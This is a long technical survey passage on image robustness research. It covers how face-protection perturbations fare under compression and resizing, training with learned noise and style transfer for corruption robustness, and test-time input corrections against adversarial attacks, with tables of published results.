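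These three changes raise the average for every defence. On SimSwap, plain PGD has an overall relative robustness of 0.73, although JPEG at quality 70 and strong blur each remove more than 90% of its effect on identity. PGD's identity ratio averages 0.70 over all eight changes, but only 0.22 over the two JPEG settings and strong blur. DF-RAP averages 0.92 and 0.80, so its lead is much larger on JPEG and strong blur, the changes that matter most.

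The ratio is close to meaningless on generators that a defence barely affects. Plain PGD has an overall robustness of 0.997 on DiffFace, where there is almost no protection to lose. Its robustness on DiffSwap is only 0.44, apparently because of the sign of the quality score, which is 4.0 with no change and about −4.9 after every change, even noise too weak to affect the pixel error. The ratio for this measure is therefore about −1.2, and averaging it with ratios of 1 for the other three measures gives 0.44.

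### Why the benchmark calibrates identity

Many earlier studies measured damage to identity by comparing the generator's output for the protected photograph with its output for the original. A perturbation can score well on this test by changing the output in ways that don't hide the person. On DiffAE, another attribute editor, Latent Attack scores better than plain PGD, with an identity loss of 0.506 compared with 0.284. Baek and colleagues attribute its high score mainly to artefacts in the background.

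The calibrated identity ratio, which compares the output with the original photograph instead, reverses the order, with Latent Attack scoring 0.012 and plain PGD 0.118.

How well DF-RAP performs also depends on the measure. On StarGAN, JPEG at quality 90 raises its pixel error by 24% but lowers its identity ratio from 0.100 to 0.038, so the edited picture is more distorted but the person in it is easier to recognise. Pixel error is probably the fairer measure because StarGAN isn't meant to change identity, though someone worried about being recognised might disagree.

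### JPEG and resizing in sequence

All of these tests change a photograph only once. In practice, software may resize a photograph to fit a screen and then compress it for sending, and a single screenshot can involve both. Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences against compression and resizing in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* They used the first 100 faces of CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. Each protected photograph went through JPEG at quality 75, resizing to half its width and height, or JPEG followed by resizing.

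The main measure is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images $a$ and $b$ in small windows:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean brightness in a window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by values near zero. In these tests, $a$ is the generator's output for the protected photograph and $b$ its output for the undefended original. A score of 1 means the protection made no difference, so a lower score is better for the defence.

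| Defence | Software it should disrupt | No change | JPEG | Resizing | JPEG, then resizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-RAP | StarGAN | 0.513 | 0.676 | 0.853 | 0.881 |
| Anti-Forgery | StarGAN | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 0.892 |
| FaceLock | Diffusion-based editors | 0.520 | 0.519 | 0.625 | 0.602 |
| FaceShield | Diffusion-based editors | 0.871 | 0.894 | 0.872 | 0.884 |
| AdvDM(−) | Hallo (talking faces) | 0.543 | 0.645 | 0.700 | 0.709 |
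| Mist | Hallo | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.628 | 0.649 |
| PhotoGuard | Hallo | 0.538 | 0.579 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Silencer-I | Hallo | 0.469 | 0.605 | 0.670 | 0.697 |

After both steps, DF-RAP's similarity to the undefended output rises from 0.513 to 0.881, so most of its protection is gone. The signal-to-noise ratio, measured against the same output, rises from 12.9 to 27.4 decibels, which means the squared error is about 28 times smaller.

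The remaining gap between the score and 1 may not reflect any protection, because compressing and shrinking a photograph probably changes the edit slightly even without a perturbation. Anti-Forgery, tested against the same software, scores about 0.89 in all three cases, which may be roughly what an unprotected photograph would score. Sun and colleagues don't include unprotected photographs that went through the same steps, so this is a guess.

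Most of the damage to DF-RAP comes from resizing. If a similarity of 1 counts as no protection, DF-RAP keeps about two-thirds of its effect after JPEG alone but less than a third after resizing alone. Shrinking a photograph averages neighbouring pixels, as blurring does, so this agrees with the benchmark's StarGAN results, where DF-RAP held up fairly well under JPEG but failed after a strong blur. Many platforms shrink large photographs, so a good imitation of their whole processing might have prepared DF-RAP for resizing, but its training evidently did not.

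Sun and colleagues conclude that compressing and resizing an image in sequence damages the defences more than either step alone. Their results support this for DF-RAP and for the four defences against Hallo, which turns a photograph and a sound recording into a video of the person talking. For those four, though, the similarity is only 0.01 to 0.03 higher after the sequence than after resizing alone. For Anti-Forgery, FaceLock and FaceShield, one of the single steps does slightly more damage than both together.

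Other measures can also give a different order. For AdvDM(−), the distance between the sets of generated and undefended images (FID) is 60 after JPEG, 76 after both steps and 90 after resizing. Lower values mean less protection, so JPEG alone is the most harmful by this measure. Protection still clearly falls overall. For all four talking-face defences, the error in lip movement drops from 18–20 to about 10 after both steps, which makes the forged videos much more convincing.

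### Single changes and sequences

A table of single changes gives only loose limits on what a sequence will do. Imagine that a perturbation consists of many parts, that each contributes a fixed share of the protection, and that every change destroys some of them. If JPEG alone destroys a share $a$ and resizing alone a share $b$, the loss after both is

$$\max(a, b)\ \le\ \text{loss}\ \le\ \min(1,\ a+b)$$

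The loss from both changes together is at the lower limit if they destroy the same parts of the perturbation, and at the upper limit if they overlap as little as possible. For DF-RAP, again counting a similarity of 1 as no protection, $a$ is 0.34 and $b$ is 0.70, so the combined loss could be anything from 70% to 100%. The measured loss is 76%, so JPEG and resizing seem to destroy largely the same fine detail in DF-RAP's perturbations. Another defence with the same scores for JPEG alone and resizing alone could lose all its protection when the two are combined.

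Real perturbations don't always behave this simply. FaceLock loses 22% after resizing but only 17% after JPEG and resizing, which is below the lower limit. This may be chance, since the test used only 100 photographs. JPEG may also change the photograph in a way that disturbs the edit by itself.

Sun and colleagues compressed images first and then resized them, although the everyday case they describe is the reverse. The order also matters because JPEG works on blocks of 8×8 pixels. After a photograph's width and height are halved, each block covers 16×16 of the original pixels, so the compression rounds off coarser patterns. A perturbation that survives JPEG at full size might not survive it at half size. Resizing first could be more harmful than the order they tested, and it may well be more common.

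Nobody can test every sequence, because the 270 combinations of transformation and strength in the collection of Yao and colleagues already make 72,900 ordered pairs. Their tests apply one change at a time, so EOLT's good scores don't show how it would do on a photograph that has been resized and then compressed. Adding a few realistic sequences to the usual table would take little extra work. Resizing followed by JPEG is an obvious first choice, and cropping, resizing and JPEG in that order would be a good second. Each test needs an unprotected photograph with the same treatment as a control, or it will be hard to tell how much of the remaining effect comes from the protection.

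## Learned noise and style transfer in training

Most damage to photographs comes from ordinary causes rather than attackers. Dim light adds noise, lenses blur the picture, snow hides part of the scene, and software compresses the file. A designer can prepare a classifier for this damage by altering its training images, and a neural network can learn how to alter them. The classifier then receives test images without any repair, and researchers usually test it on ImageNet-C.

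### Learning the most harmful noise

Adding random noise to training images is an old idea with mixed results, and some studies found that it helped only against the same noise. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, argued that those studies had used the wrong strength. If the noise is too strong, the network adapts to that noise alone, and if it is too weak, the images hardly differ from clean ones. Their best setting for a ResNet-50 was Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, added to half the images in each batch. This is heavy enough to push about a third of mid-grey values to one end of the scale or the other.

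They then replaced the Gaussian noise with noise that a second network learns to make, and called the method adversarial noise training. The second network, the generator $g_\phi$, turns Gaussian random numbers $z$ into noise, and the two networks train against each other:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[L\left(\theta,\ \mathrm{clip}(x+g_\phi(z)),\ y\right)\right]$$

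Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $\phi$ for the generator's. The formula resembles ordinary adversarial training, but the generator doesn't take the image as input. It learns one distribution of noise that degrades the classifier's performance on average, and each training image gets a new sample from it.

The total size of the noise is fixed so that the generator cannot raise the loss simply by making the noise stronger. The generator computes the noise at each pixel only from the random numbers at that pixel, so the noise at neighbouring pixels is independent. With fewer than 1,000 weights, the generator can learn little more than how often each noise value should occur and how the colour channels should vary together.

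Learned noise typically caused mistakes in an ordinary classifier at a smaller size than Gaussian noise did. Rusak and colleagues scaled up random draws of each until the classifier made a mistake. The median size needed was 15.7 for learned noise and 39.0 for Gaussian noise.

Training alternates between the two networks:

1. The generator takes several steps that raise the classifier's loss.
2. The classifier trains on a batch in which 50% of the images are clean, 30% have noise from the current generator and 20% have noise from earlier versions of it.
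3. Three times per pass over the data, a new generator trained from scratch against the current classifier replaces the old one.

The earlier versions keep the classifier from forgetting how to handle noise it has already learned. Leaving them out lowered ImageNet-C accuracy from 51.1% to 48.9%. The restarts, which the paper calls crucial, prevent the generator from getting stuck on one kind of noise.

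After this training, learned noise had to be six times as large (95.4) to cause a mistake, even when it came from newly trained generators. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, from 76.1% to 76.0%.

The classifier also became slightly harder to attack. Under PGD with a tiny perturbation limit of 0.001, it kept 28.6% accuracy, compared with 18.1% for the ordinary network and 58.5% for an adversarially trained one. But resistance to attacks is a poor guide to resistance to ordinary damage. Rusak and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one on ImageNet-C, at 29.1% against 39.2%, and that accuracy on fog fell from 46% to 6%.

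### Scoring the noise tests separately

Three of the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions are noise, so a network trained on noise has an advantage. Rusak and colleagues noticed that the generator's noise sometimes resembled the benchmark's, and worried that a high score might reflect overfitting to those three tests. They therefore reported a second average over the other 12 corruptions. They also put brackets around any score based partly or wholly on a corruption used in training.

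The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in percent. AugMix is a rival method that trains on mixtures of randomly edited copies of each image. Style transfer means training partly on photographs altered to look like paintings.

| Training | All 15 corruptions | 12 without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Style transfer | 45.2 | 46.6 |
| Speckle noise | 46.4 | 44.5 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 50.4 |
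| Gaussian noise, one strength | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| Learned noise, independent pixels | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| Learned noise, correlated pixels | 50.4 | 47.0 |
| Correlated learned noise and style transfer | 52.6 | 50.6 |

Learned noise with independent pixels leads AugMix by almost three points averaged over all 15 corruptions, but trails it by almost three on the 12 that are not noise. It raises accuracy on the three noise tests from about 27% to 65%, which accounts for roughly two-thirds of its overall gain.

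Speckle noise and style transfer also swap ranks when noise corruptions are excluded from the score. Speckle is not one of the 15 test corruptions, so a rule against training on those corruptions would allow it. But it is similar to the Gaussian and shot noise in the test, so training on it gives an advantage that a separate non-noise score reveals.

The second column is also the better measure of what the learning adds. Gaussian noise at the right strength already raises the non-noise score from 42.3% to 47.1%. Learned noise adds only 0.6 points to that, compared with about seven on the noise tests. Most of the benefit for other kinds of damage therefore seems to come from the strength of the noise, not its learned form. On a DenseNet-121, learned noise raised the non-noise score by 2.8 points, about half as much as on the ResNet-50.

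### Correlated noise and snow

Snowflakes and raindrops cover groups of neighbouring pixels, a pattern that noise drawn independently for each pixel can't reproduce. Rusak and colleagues therefore let one layer of the noise generator combine a 3×3 neighbourhood, so that the noise could form small clumps.

Accuracy on snow was 33% with ordinary training, 36% with independent learned noise and 39% with correlated noise. The paper attributes the extra three points to the resemblance between snow and the clumps in the correlated noise. That is plausible, but the correlated noise was also about half as large, to keep the task about equally hard for the classifier. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the clumps from that of the smaller noise.

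Correlated noise was no improvement overall. It did slightly worse on most of the other corruptions, and accuracy on defocus blur fell from 47% to 44%.

### Repainting the training images

Neural style transfer repaints a photograph in the style of another picture. It can turn smooth fur into thick brushstrokes, which the simple tone and colour edits of the "stylisation" family cannot do.

The usual method is adaptive instance normalisation (AdaIN), the same operation that SimSwap uses to insert an identity. Here a fixed network $E$ converts the photograph $c$ and a painting $s$ into features, AdaIN gives the photograph's features the painting's means and standard deviations, and a trained decoder $D$ turns the result back into a picture:

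$$x' = D\left((1-\alpha)\,E(c) + \alpha\,\mathrm{AdaIN}(E(c), E(s))\right)$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength, from 0 for a plain reconstruction to 1 for the full style. The means and standard deviations capture much of a picture's colour, contrast and texture. The layout of the features stays the same, so the outlines of objects mostly survive.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. They wanted to stop classifiers from relying on texture. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified a picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Across many such pictures, among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 22% of the network's answers matched the shape, compared with 96% of people's. Training only on the repainted images raised the network's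 figure to 81%.

This did not make the network more robust overall. Its mean corruption error was 77.3, slightly worse than the 76.7 from ordinary training. It improved on noise and contrast, but its error rose from 75 to 89 on defocus blur, from 80 to 91 on zoom blur, from 57 to 79 on brightness and from 77 to 89 on JPEG. Part of the increase reflects a general loss of accuracy, because the network got only 60% of undamaged photographs right, down from 76%.

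Training on ordinary and repainted images together worked much better. The mean corruption error fell to 69.3, with better results on 13 of the 15 corruptions and slightly worse results on zoom blur and brightness. In a separate test with stronger blurs, networks trained on repainted images were again more vulnerable. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain a lot of fine, sharp detail, so the network comes to rely on sharp edges, which a blur removes.

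Further training on ordinary photographs also undid more than half of the mixed network's improvement, raising its error to 73.8. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) reports a similar reversal in a network trained only on repainted images, which relied on texture in 80% of cases after further training on ordinary ones. To keep the benefit, training apparently has to include repainted images until the end.

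### Shape or variety

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness to the network's new reliance on shape. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* by training networks on several kinds of altered images from 20 ImageNet classes. The middle column shows how often the network named the shape in 100 pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

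| Altered training images | Shape answers out of 100 | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 64.7 |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6 |
| Line drawings (edge maps) | 46 | 62.0 |
| Repainted line drawings | 55 | 71.8 |
| Repainted line drawings blended with the photographs | 22 | 79.0 |

Training on line drawings made the network rely more on shape than training on repainted photographs did, but the network trained on line drawings handled corruptions slightly worse than one with ordinary training. The most robust network relied less on shape than any of the others trained on altered images. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the robustness comes from the variety of styles, and that the preference for shape is a by-product. The results for other network types are consistent with this.

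Taking the styles from other photographs in the same dataset worked almost as well as taking them from paintings. Styles seem to help when they make the images vary a lot in appearance but still look fairly natural.

### Stylised synthetic images

The most recent work on classifiers, *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025), combines style transfer with a million training images generated by a diffusion model. Such images tend to have convincing shapes but slightly wrong textures, so the researchers expected style transfer to help by replacing the textures.

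Applying style transfer to synthetic images lowers their quality by the usual measure, FID, which is their distance from real images. For CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, stylising half of the synthetic images raised FID from 3.3 to 13.1. Classifiers still did best when 40 to 50% of the synthetic training images were stylised.

The next table shows accuracy on corrupted versions of CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, broken down by the augmentations used in training. TinyImageNet is a low-resolution, 200-class subset of ImageNet. "Simple edits" refers to TrivialAugment, which picks geometric and tone changes at random.

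| Added to ordinary training | CIFAR-100, corrupted (%) | TinyImageNet, corrupted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.8 | 24.6 |
| Synthetic images | 52.0 | 33.7 |
| Style transfer | 62.3 | 34.8 |
| Simple edits | 65.9 | 39.4 |
| Simple edits and style transfer | 70.1 | 44.4 |
| Synthetic images and simple edits | 67.1 | 45.6 |
| All three | 71.6 | 48.0 |

Style transfer alone adds 13 points on CIFAR-100 and 10 on TinyImageNet. Simple edits alone add more, and combining them with style transfer adds only another four or five points. When synthetic images are also used, style transfer adds just 2.4 points on TinyImageNet. It still helps, but edits that take less computation apparently provide much of the same benefit. On CIFAR-100, using style transfer and the simple edits together made each pass over the data take 2.7 times as long.

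The method was trained for longer, with extra noise and blanked-out patches on the CIFAR sets. It reached 93.5% on corrupted CIFAR-10 and 74.9% on corrupted CIFAR-100, while NoisyMix, the previous leader, reached 92.8% and 72.8% when trained for equally long. The lead was much larger on TinyImageNet, at about 50% against 41%, but additional data probably explains part of that difference because the synthetic images came from a diffusion model built for ImageNet, which is larger.

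The paper gives only averages over all corruptions, so it doesn't show whether the known weakness on blur remains. It also tunes the amount of style transfer partly by accuracy on corrupted validation images. Those images probably had the same kinds of damage as the test images, so the settings may suit this benchmark better than other kinds of damage. On a second benchmark with less familiar corruptions, the three ingredients scored 61.6% on CIFAR-100, slightly below the 62.5% of a rival that combines simple edits with noise and image mixing.

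### Street scenes, corruption by corruption

*Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (Hamscher, Heinert and colleagues, 2025) reports results for each corruption. In semantic segmentation, a network labels every pixel of a picture, for example as road, car or person. Hamscher and colleagues scattered random points over each training image and assigned every pixel to its nearest point, which divided the image into irregular cells. They then repainted each cell in the style of a different painting, so the texture changes abruptly at places unrelated to the borders of objects.

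The tests used a convolutional network, DeepLabV3+, and a transformer, SegFormer, on Cityscapes, a dataset of German street scenes. Accuracy is measured by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where the prediction and the truth overlap divided by the area they cover together, averaged over the classes. The robustness score is the average mIoU on damaged images as a percentage of the mIoU on clean ones. Multiplying this score by the clean mIoU gives the approximate mIoU on damaged images, shown in the last column.

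| Network and training | Clean mIoU | Robustness score | Approximate mIoU on damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+, ordinary | 74.4 | 27.1 | 20 |
| DeepLabV3+, 16 styles per image | 63.4 | 53.9 | 34 |
| SegFormer, ordinary | 67.8 | 32.5 | 22 |
| SegFormer, 4 styles per image | 58.1 | 57.8 | 34 |

The robustness score of DeepLabV3+ doubles, partly because it is divided by a lower clean score. Without that division, the gain is still large, at about 70%. Scores on clean images drop considerably, mainly for rare classes. DeepLabV3+ loses about one point on roads but 26 on motorcycles. Repainting only half of the cells keeps the clean score at 71.1 and reportedly preserves most of the robustness.

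DeepLabV3+ improved a lot on uniform noise, very low contrast, phase noise (which scrambles the positions of the waves that make up an image) and high-pass filtering (which removes broad areas of light and dark and leaves the edges). It improved least on blur. Repainting whole images helped a little there, but repainting only some of the cells made almost no difference, although it was enough for most of the gain on uniform noise. SegFormer also improved only slightly on blur. The networks that did best on blur had trained on images smoothed by a diffusion filter, as one would expect, since those images resemble the blurred test images.

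Style transfer also appeared to protect against attacks, but the only attack tested was the fast gradient sign method. SegFormer's accuracy under the targeted version rose as the perturbation grew, which the paper interprets as a sign that the single step overshoots. Robustness might be much lower under a many-step attack such as PGD.

### What noise and style transfer take away

Heavy noise hides small differences between neighbouring pixels, so the classifier has to rely on patterns across larger areas. Style transfer replaces the image's fine detail with detail from a random painting, which doesn't help identify the object. It also makes colours and contrast unreliable, but outlines remain useful.

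The detailed results of Rusak and colleagues allow a direct comparison on ImageNet-C. The figures are accuracies in percent, and the style-transfer column gives results for the mixed network of Geirhos and colleagues.

| Test corruption | Ordinary | Learned noise, independent | Learned noise, correlated | Style transfer | Correlated noise and style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (average of three) | 27 | 65 | 64 | 39 | 61 |
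| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 44 | 43 | 41 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27 | 37 | 36 | 32 | 39 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 42 | 45 | 46 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 40 | 38 | 36 | 37 |
| Snow | 33 | 36 | 39 | 41 | 48 |
| Frost | 38 | 46 | 46 | 42 | 52 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 44 | 47 | 55 |
| Brightness | 68 | 70 | 69 | 67 | 68 |
| Contrast | 39 | 43 | 41 | 43 | 49 |
| Elastic warping | 45 | 49 | 49 | 50 | 53 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 55 | 56 | 59 |
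| JPEG | 53 | 62 | 61 | 58 | 59 |

Both methods help most against corruptions that affect fine detail, such as noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. Learned noise works much better than style transfer against noise and slightly better against JPEG compression, but style transfer works better against snow.

Fog is the only corruption on which learned noise makes the classifier perform worse. Fog covers the picture with broad, smooth patches of grey, which may more easily mislead a classifier that has learned to use broad patterns.

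Noise training also helps with every type of blur here, by up to ten points. In the face-protection experiments, however, perturbations trained on noise offered almost no protection after a blur. The tasks differ in that a blurred photograph still shows the object a classifier has to recognise, while blur can remove a protective perturbation almost completely.

Style transfer helps little on the stylisation family, where accuracy falls by one point on brightness and rises by four on contrast. Accuracy on elastic warping, the only geometric test, improves by about five points with either method. Style transfer changes colours a great deal, but ImageNet-C has no colour-space test, so the effect on colour-space changes is unknown.

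The combination does much better than either method alone on snow, frost, fog and contrast. On fog it gains nine points, while noise alone loses two and style transfer alone gains one. Some of this advantage may come from differences in training, since Rusak and colleagues trained the combined network themselves but took the style-transfer network from the earlier study. Results on zoom blur and brightness hardly change, and on defocus blur the combination does worse than either method alone.

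Combining style transfer with plain Gaussian noise works almost as well as combining it with correlated learned noise on the 12 non-noise corruptions, averaging about 50.5% compared with 50.6%. It also scores 48% on snow. The learned version is ahead only on the noise tests, by about five points, so the noise generator is probably not worth the extra work for designers who mainly expect other kinds of corruption.

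## Learned corrections applied to the input at test time

A designer who can't retrain a classifier can still change each image just before the classifier receives it. The Barrage of Random Transforms changes images at random, regardless of what is wrong with them. The three corrections discussed here depend on the image or on the batch it arrives in. One moves the pixels, one filters them, and one replaces them with newly generated ones, and these differences largely determine which damage each correction can undo.

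### A predicted rotation, shift or scale

Li, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Defense Transformers for Counterattacking Adversarial Examples*, trained a network to choose one affine transformation for each incoming image. They call the network a defence transformer, but it is unrelated to the transformer networks in language models. It sets all six numbers of the affine map $g(p) = Ap + b$, four in the matrix $A$ and two in the vector $b$, so it can rotate, scale, shear and shift the image.

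The idea comes from the fragility of plain adversarial perturbations, which often fail after the image is rotated or shifted. But random transformations also harm the classifier. On CIFAR-10, applying one random affine transformation to each image lowered accuracy on clean images from 93.5% to 37.0%, and raised accuracy on images attacked with ten-step PGD from 0% to only 23.4%.

Li and colleagues then tried up to 1,000 random changes on each image and stopped at the first one that gave the correct label. Accuracy became very high, which they take as evidence that a corrective change exists. This evidence is weak because the correct label determines when the search stops. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so random guessing would hit the correct label within ten tries for 65% of images and within 100 tries for nearly all of them. They also prove an upper bound on the error that remains after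 a correction, but the bound grows with image size and guarantees a correction only when the bound is small.

The hard part is choosing the change without the label. The defence transformer has two parts. A U-Net, a common type of image-to-image network, first alters the pixel values. A second network then predicts the six numbers and resamples the image accordingly. Training goes as follows:

1. Attack every training image with several methods.
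2. Pass the attacked images through both parts and on to the classifier, whose weights stay fixed.
3. Adjust the two parts so that the classifier's loss on the correct label falls.

The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent. The StAdv and ADef attacks bend the image slightly instead of changing pixel values. HGD, the denoiser used for comparison, has a similar U-Net but no affine step.

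| Correction | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 10 steps | StAdv | ADef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| Random affine change | 37.0 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 32.9 | 33.7 |
| Denoiser (HGD) | 93.2 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 44.7 | 82.6 |
| Learned affine change alone | 78.8 | 57.2 | 64.2 | 73.8 | 52.9 |
| U-Net and learned affine change | 90.4 | 92.3 | 91.1 | 85.6 | 86.9 |

The learned affine transformation works much better than a random one, but it is far from enough alone. Adding the U-Net raises accuracy under PGD by 27 points. The denoiser does nearly as well under PGD without any geometric change, so repairing pixel values probably accounts for most of the result.

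The affine step may matter more against StAdv, where the full defence scores 41 points higher than the denoiser on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, the lead is less than two points (61.2% versus 59.5%). The two defences also differ in how they learn, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the affine step.

The affine step probably can't repair much of an attacked image. Apart from a little smoothing, it moves the perturbation with the picture and removes none of it. Its six parameters also can't reverse StAdv, which shifts different parts of the image by different amounts. When the affine step helps, it is because the classifier reacts less to the perturbation in its new position.

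With the defence, the classifier gets more one-step-attacked images right than clean ones, which is a suspiciously good result. On CIFAR-100 it scores 75.5% on attacked images, while the undefended classifier scores only 71.1% on clean ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the correction also fixes some images the classifier misclassified before the attack. A more likely explanation is that the attack computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation contains information about that label. A network trained on many such images can learn to use this information, which would inflate the scores.

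### When the attacker knows about the correction

All the scores above come from attacks on the bare classifier. The attacker did not know that a correction would follow. On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues also let the attacker compute gradients through the correction and the classifier together:

| Attack on CIFAR-100 | No defence (%) | Attacker unaware of the defence (%) | Attacker aware of the defence (%) |
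|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 0.03 | 66.6 | 0.03 |
| StAdv | 0.7 | 59.0 | 1.8 |
| ADef | 9.9 | 61.8 | 11.1 |

The correction barely helps against an informed attacker. The informed PGD attack was allowed perturbations of up to 8/255, but 4/255 was enough to reduce accuracy to 0.01%. The authors still call their method more robust than the denoiser because it scores one or two points higher under StAdv and ADef, but they acknowledge that both are vulnerable.

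An attacker may not need to know the details of the defence. On CIFAR-10, EOT reduced accuracy with the defence to 50.7% in a test that treats the attacker as an outsider, although the defence had not been trained on such perturbations. A perturbation that works across a range of rotations and shifts will often still work under the particular one that the network picks.

### Translations realign better than rotations

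The defence transformer changes the image once and does not reverse the change. *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes many small changes and reverses each one inside the network. Nothing in this defence is learned, but it provides a direct comparison of two geometric changes.

The defence shifts the image by every whole-pixel step up to $d$ pixels in each direction, which gives $N = (2d+1)^2$ copies, or 49 for $d = 3$. Each copy goes through the first part of the network, $\phi$. The defence then shifts the resulting feature map back and averages all of them:

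$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\left(\phi(g_i(x))\right)$$

Here $g_i$ is a shift and $A_i$ the step that realigns the features. The rest of the network runs once, on the average.

After realignment, the picture's features should agree across copies and survive averaging, while the perturbation's effects agree less and partly cancel. If the effects in 49 copies were uncorrelated and equally large, averaging would shrink them to a seventh of their original size. In one network, Lao and colleagues measured average correlations between 0.09 and 0.41, depending on the layer. At a correlation of 0.3, averaging would shrink the effects only to about 56%.

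A repeat of the test used rotations instead of shifts. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet under PGD with a limit of 4/255. Without the defence, accuracy was 9.5%.

| Level $d$ | Translations (%) | Rotations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.5 | 20.8 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 22.0 | 15.6 |

Translations do better at the two higher levels and keep improving as the shifts get larger, while rotations get worse. The paper attributes this to how well the features realign. After the inverse step, features from shifted images have a cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.90 with those of the original image, depending on the layer. The similarity is lower at every layer for rotated images, ranging from 0.58 to 0.80.

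This has two likely causes. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so shifting an image roughly shifts its features, but rotating an image does not generally rotate its features in the same way. Rotation also distorts the image slightly through interpolation, whereas a shift by whole pixels copies the values exactly.

Realignment can't be the whole explanation, though. At level 1, rotations do slightly better than shifts at all four attack strengths tested. Averaging after the network's second block also gives the highest accuracy, 25.9%, even though shifted features realign worst there. Shifts and rotations at the same level may also differ in strength, because a shift of two pixels has no exact equivalent in degrees.

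This defence holds up better against an informed attacker than the defence transformer does. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack from 46.4% to 55.2%. When the attacker followed the gradient through every shifted copy, accuracy was still 52.4%, so about two-thirds of the gain remained. However, that network already resists attacks without the defence, and an ordinary network might keep much less of the gain.

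### A small filter fitted to each batch

Tsai, Mao and Yang (2023), in *Convolutional Visual Prompt for Robust Visual Perception*, correct ordinary damage such as blur and noise by filtering the image:

$$x' = x + \lambda\,(k * x)$$

The kernel $k$ is usually a 3×3 grid of weights, $*$ is convolution and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The word "prompt" comes from language models, where people steer a fixed model by adding text to its input.

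At test time there are no labels, so fitting the filter requires another measure of success. The authors train a small extra network on clean images to recognise when two altered copies, such as a crop and a rotation, come from the same photograph. Its loss, in the standard form, is

$$L_s = -\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{m} \exp(\cos(z_i, z_m)/\tau)}\right]$$

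where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the features of two copies of one photograph, the sum runs over copies of all the photographs in the batch, and $\tau$ is a constant. Damage raises this loss. It averages 1.26 on clean CIFAR-10 images, 1.9 under mild Gaussian noise and 3.3 under the strongest.

For each batch of 16 images, the procedure is:

1. Start with a random filter or a standard sharpening filter.
2. Filter the images and compute the loss.
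3. Adjust the kernel and $\lambda$ to lower the loss, and repeat, five times in all.
4. If the loss is still higher than it was without a filter, go back to the starting filter.
5. Classify the filtered images.

Step 4 limits the damage from a bad fit, but it doesn't remove the filter. An image that needs no correction still gets one.

### What the filter can undo

The next table gives results on CIFAR-10-C, the small-image counterpart of ImageNet-C. Each figure is the percentage of corrupted images that a WideResNet classified correctly, averaged over five severities. The middle column gives the accuracy when the filter is left at its random starting values.

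| Corruption | No filter | Random filter, not fitted | Random filter, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 19.9 | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| Shot noise | 20.4 | 24.3 | 25.3 |
| Impulse noise | 27.4 | 31.1 | 31.1 |
| Defocus blur | 12.9 | 18.9 | 20.0 |
| Glass blur | 26.0 | 37.4 | 40.5 |
| Motion blur | 23.3 | 30.4 | 31.9 |
| Zoom blur | 71.1 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| Snow | 71.2 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Frost | 74.8 | 74.7 | 74.9 |
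| Fog | 45.7 | 49.6 | 51.7 |
| Brightness | 89.4 | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| Contrast | 58.4 | 69.1 | 70.2 |
| Elastic warping | 17.5 | 18.1 | 19.7 |
| Pixelation | 23.5 | 28.4 | 30.6 |
| JPEG | 45.1 | 40.7 | 43.4 |
| Average | 41.8 | 46.2 | 47.6 |

The filter helps most on zoom blur and glass blur, with gains of 17 and 15 points, and then on contrast. It gains 6 points on Gaussian noise. Results hardly change on snow, frost and brightness, and get slightly worse on JPEG compression.

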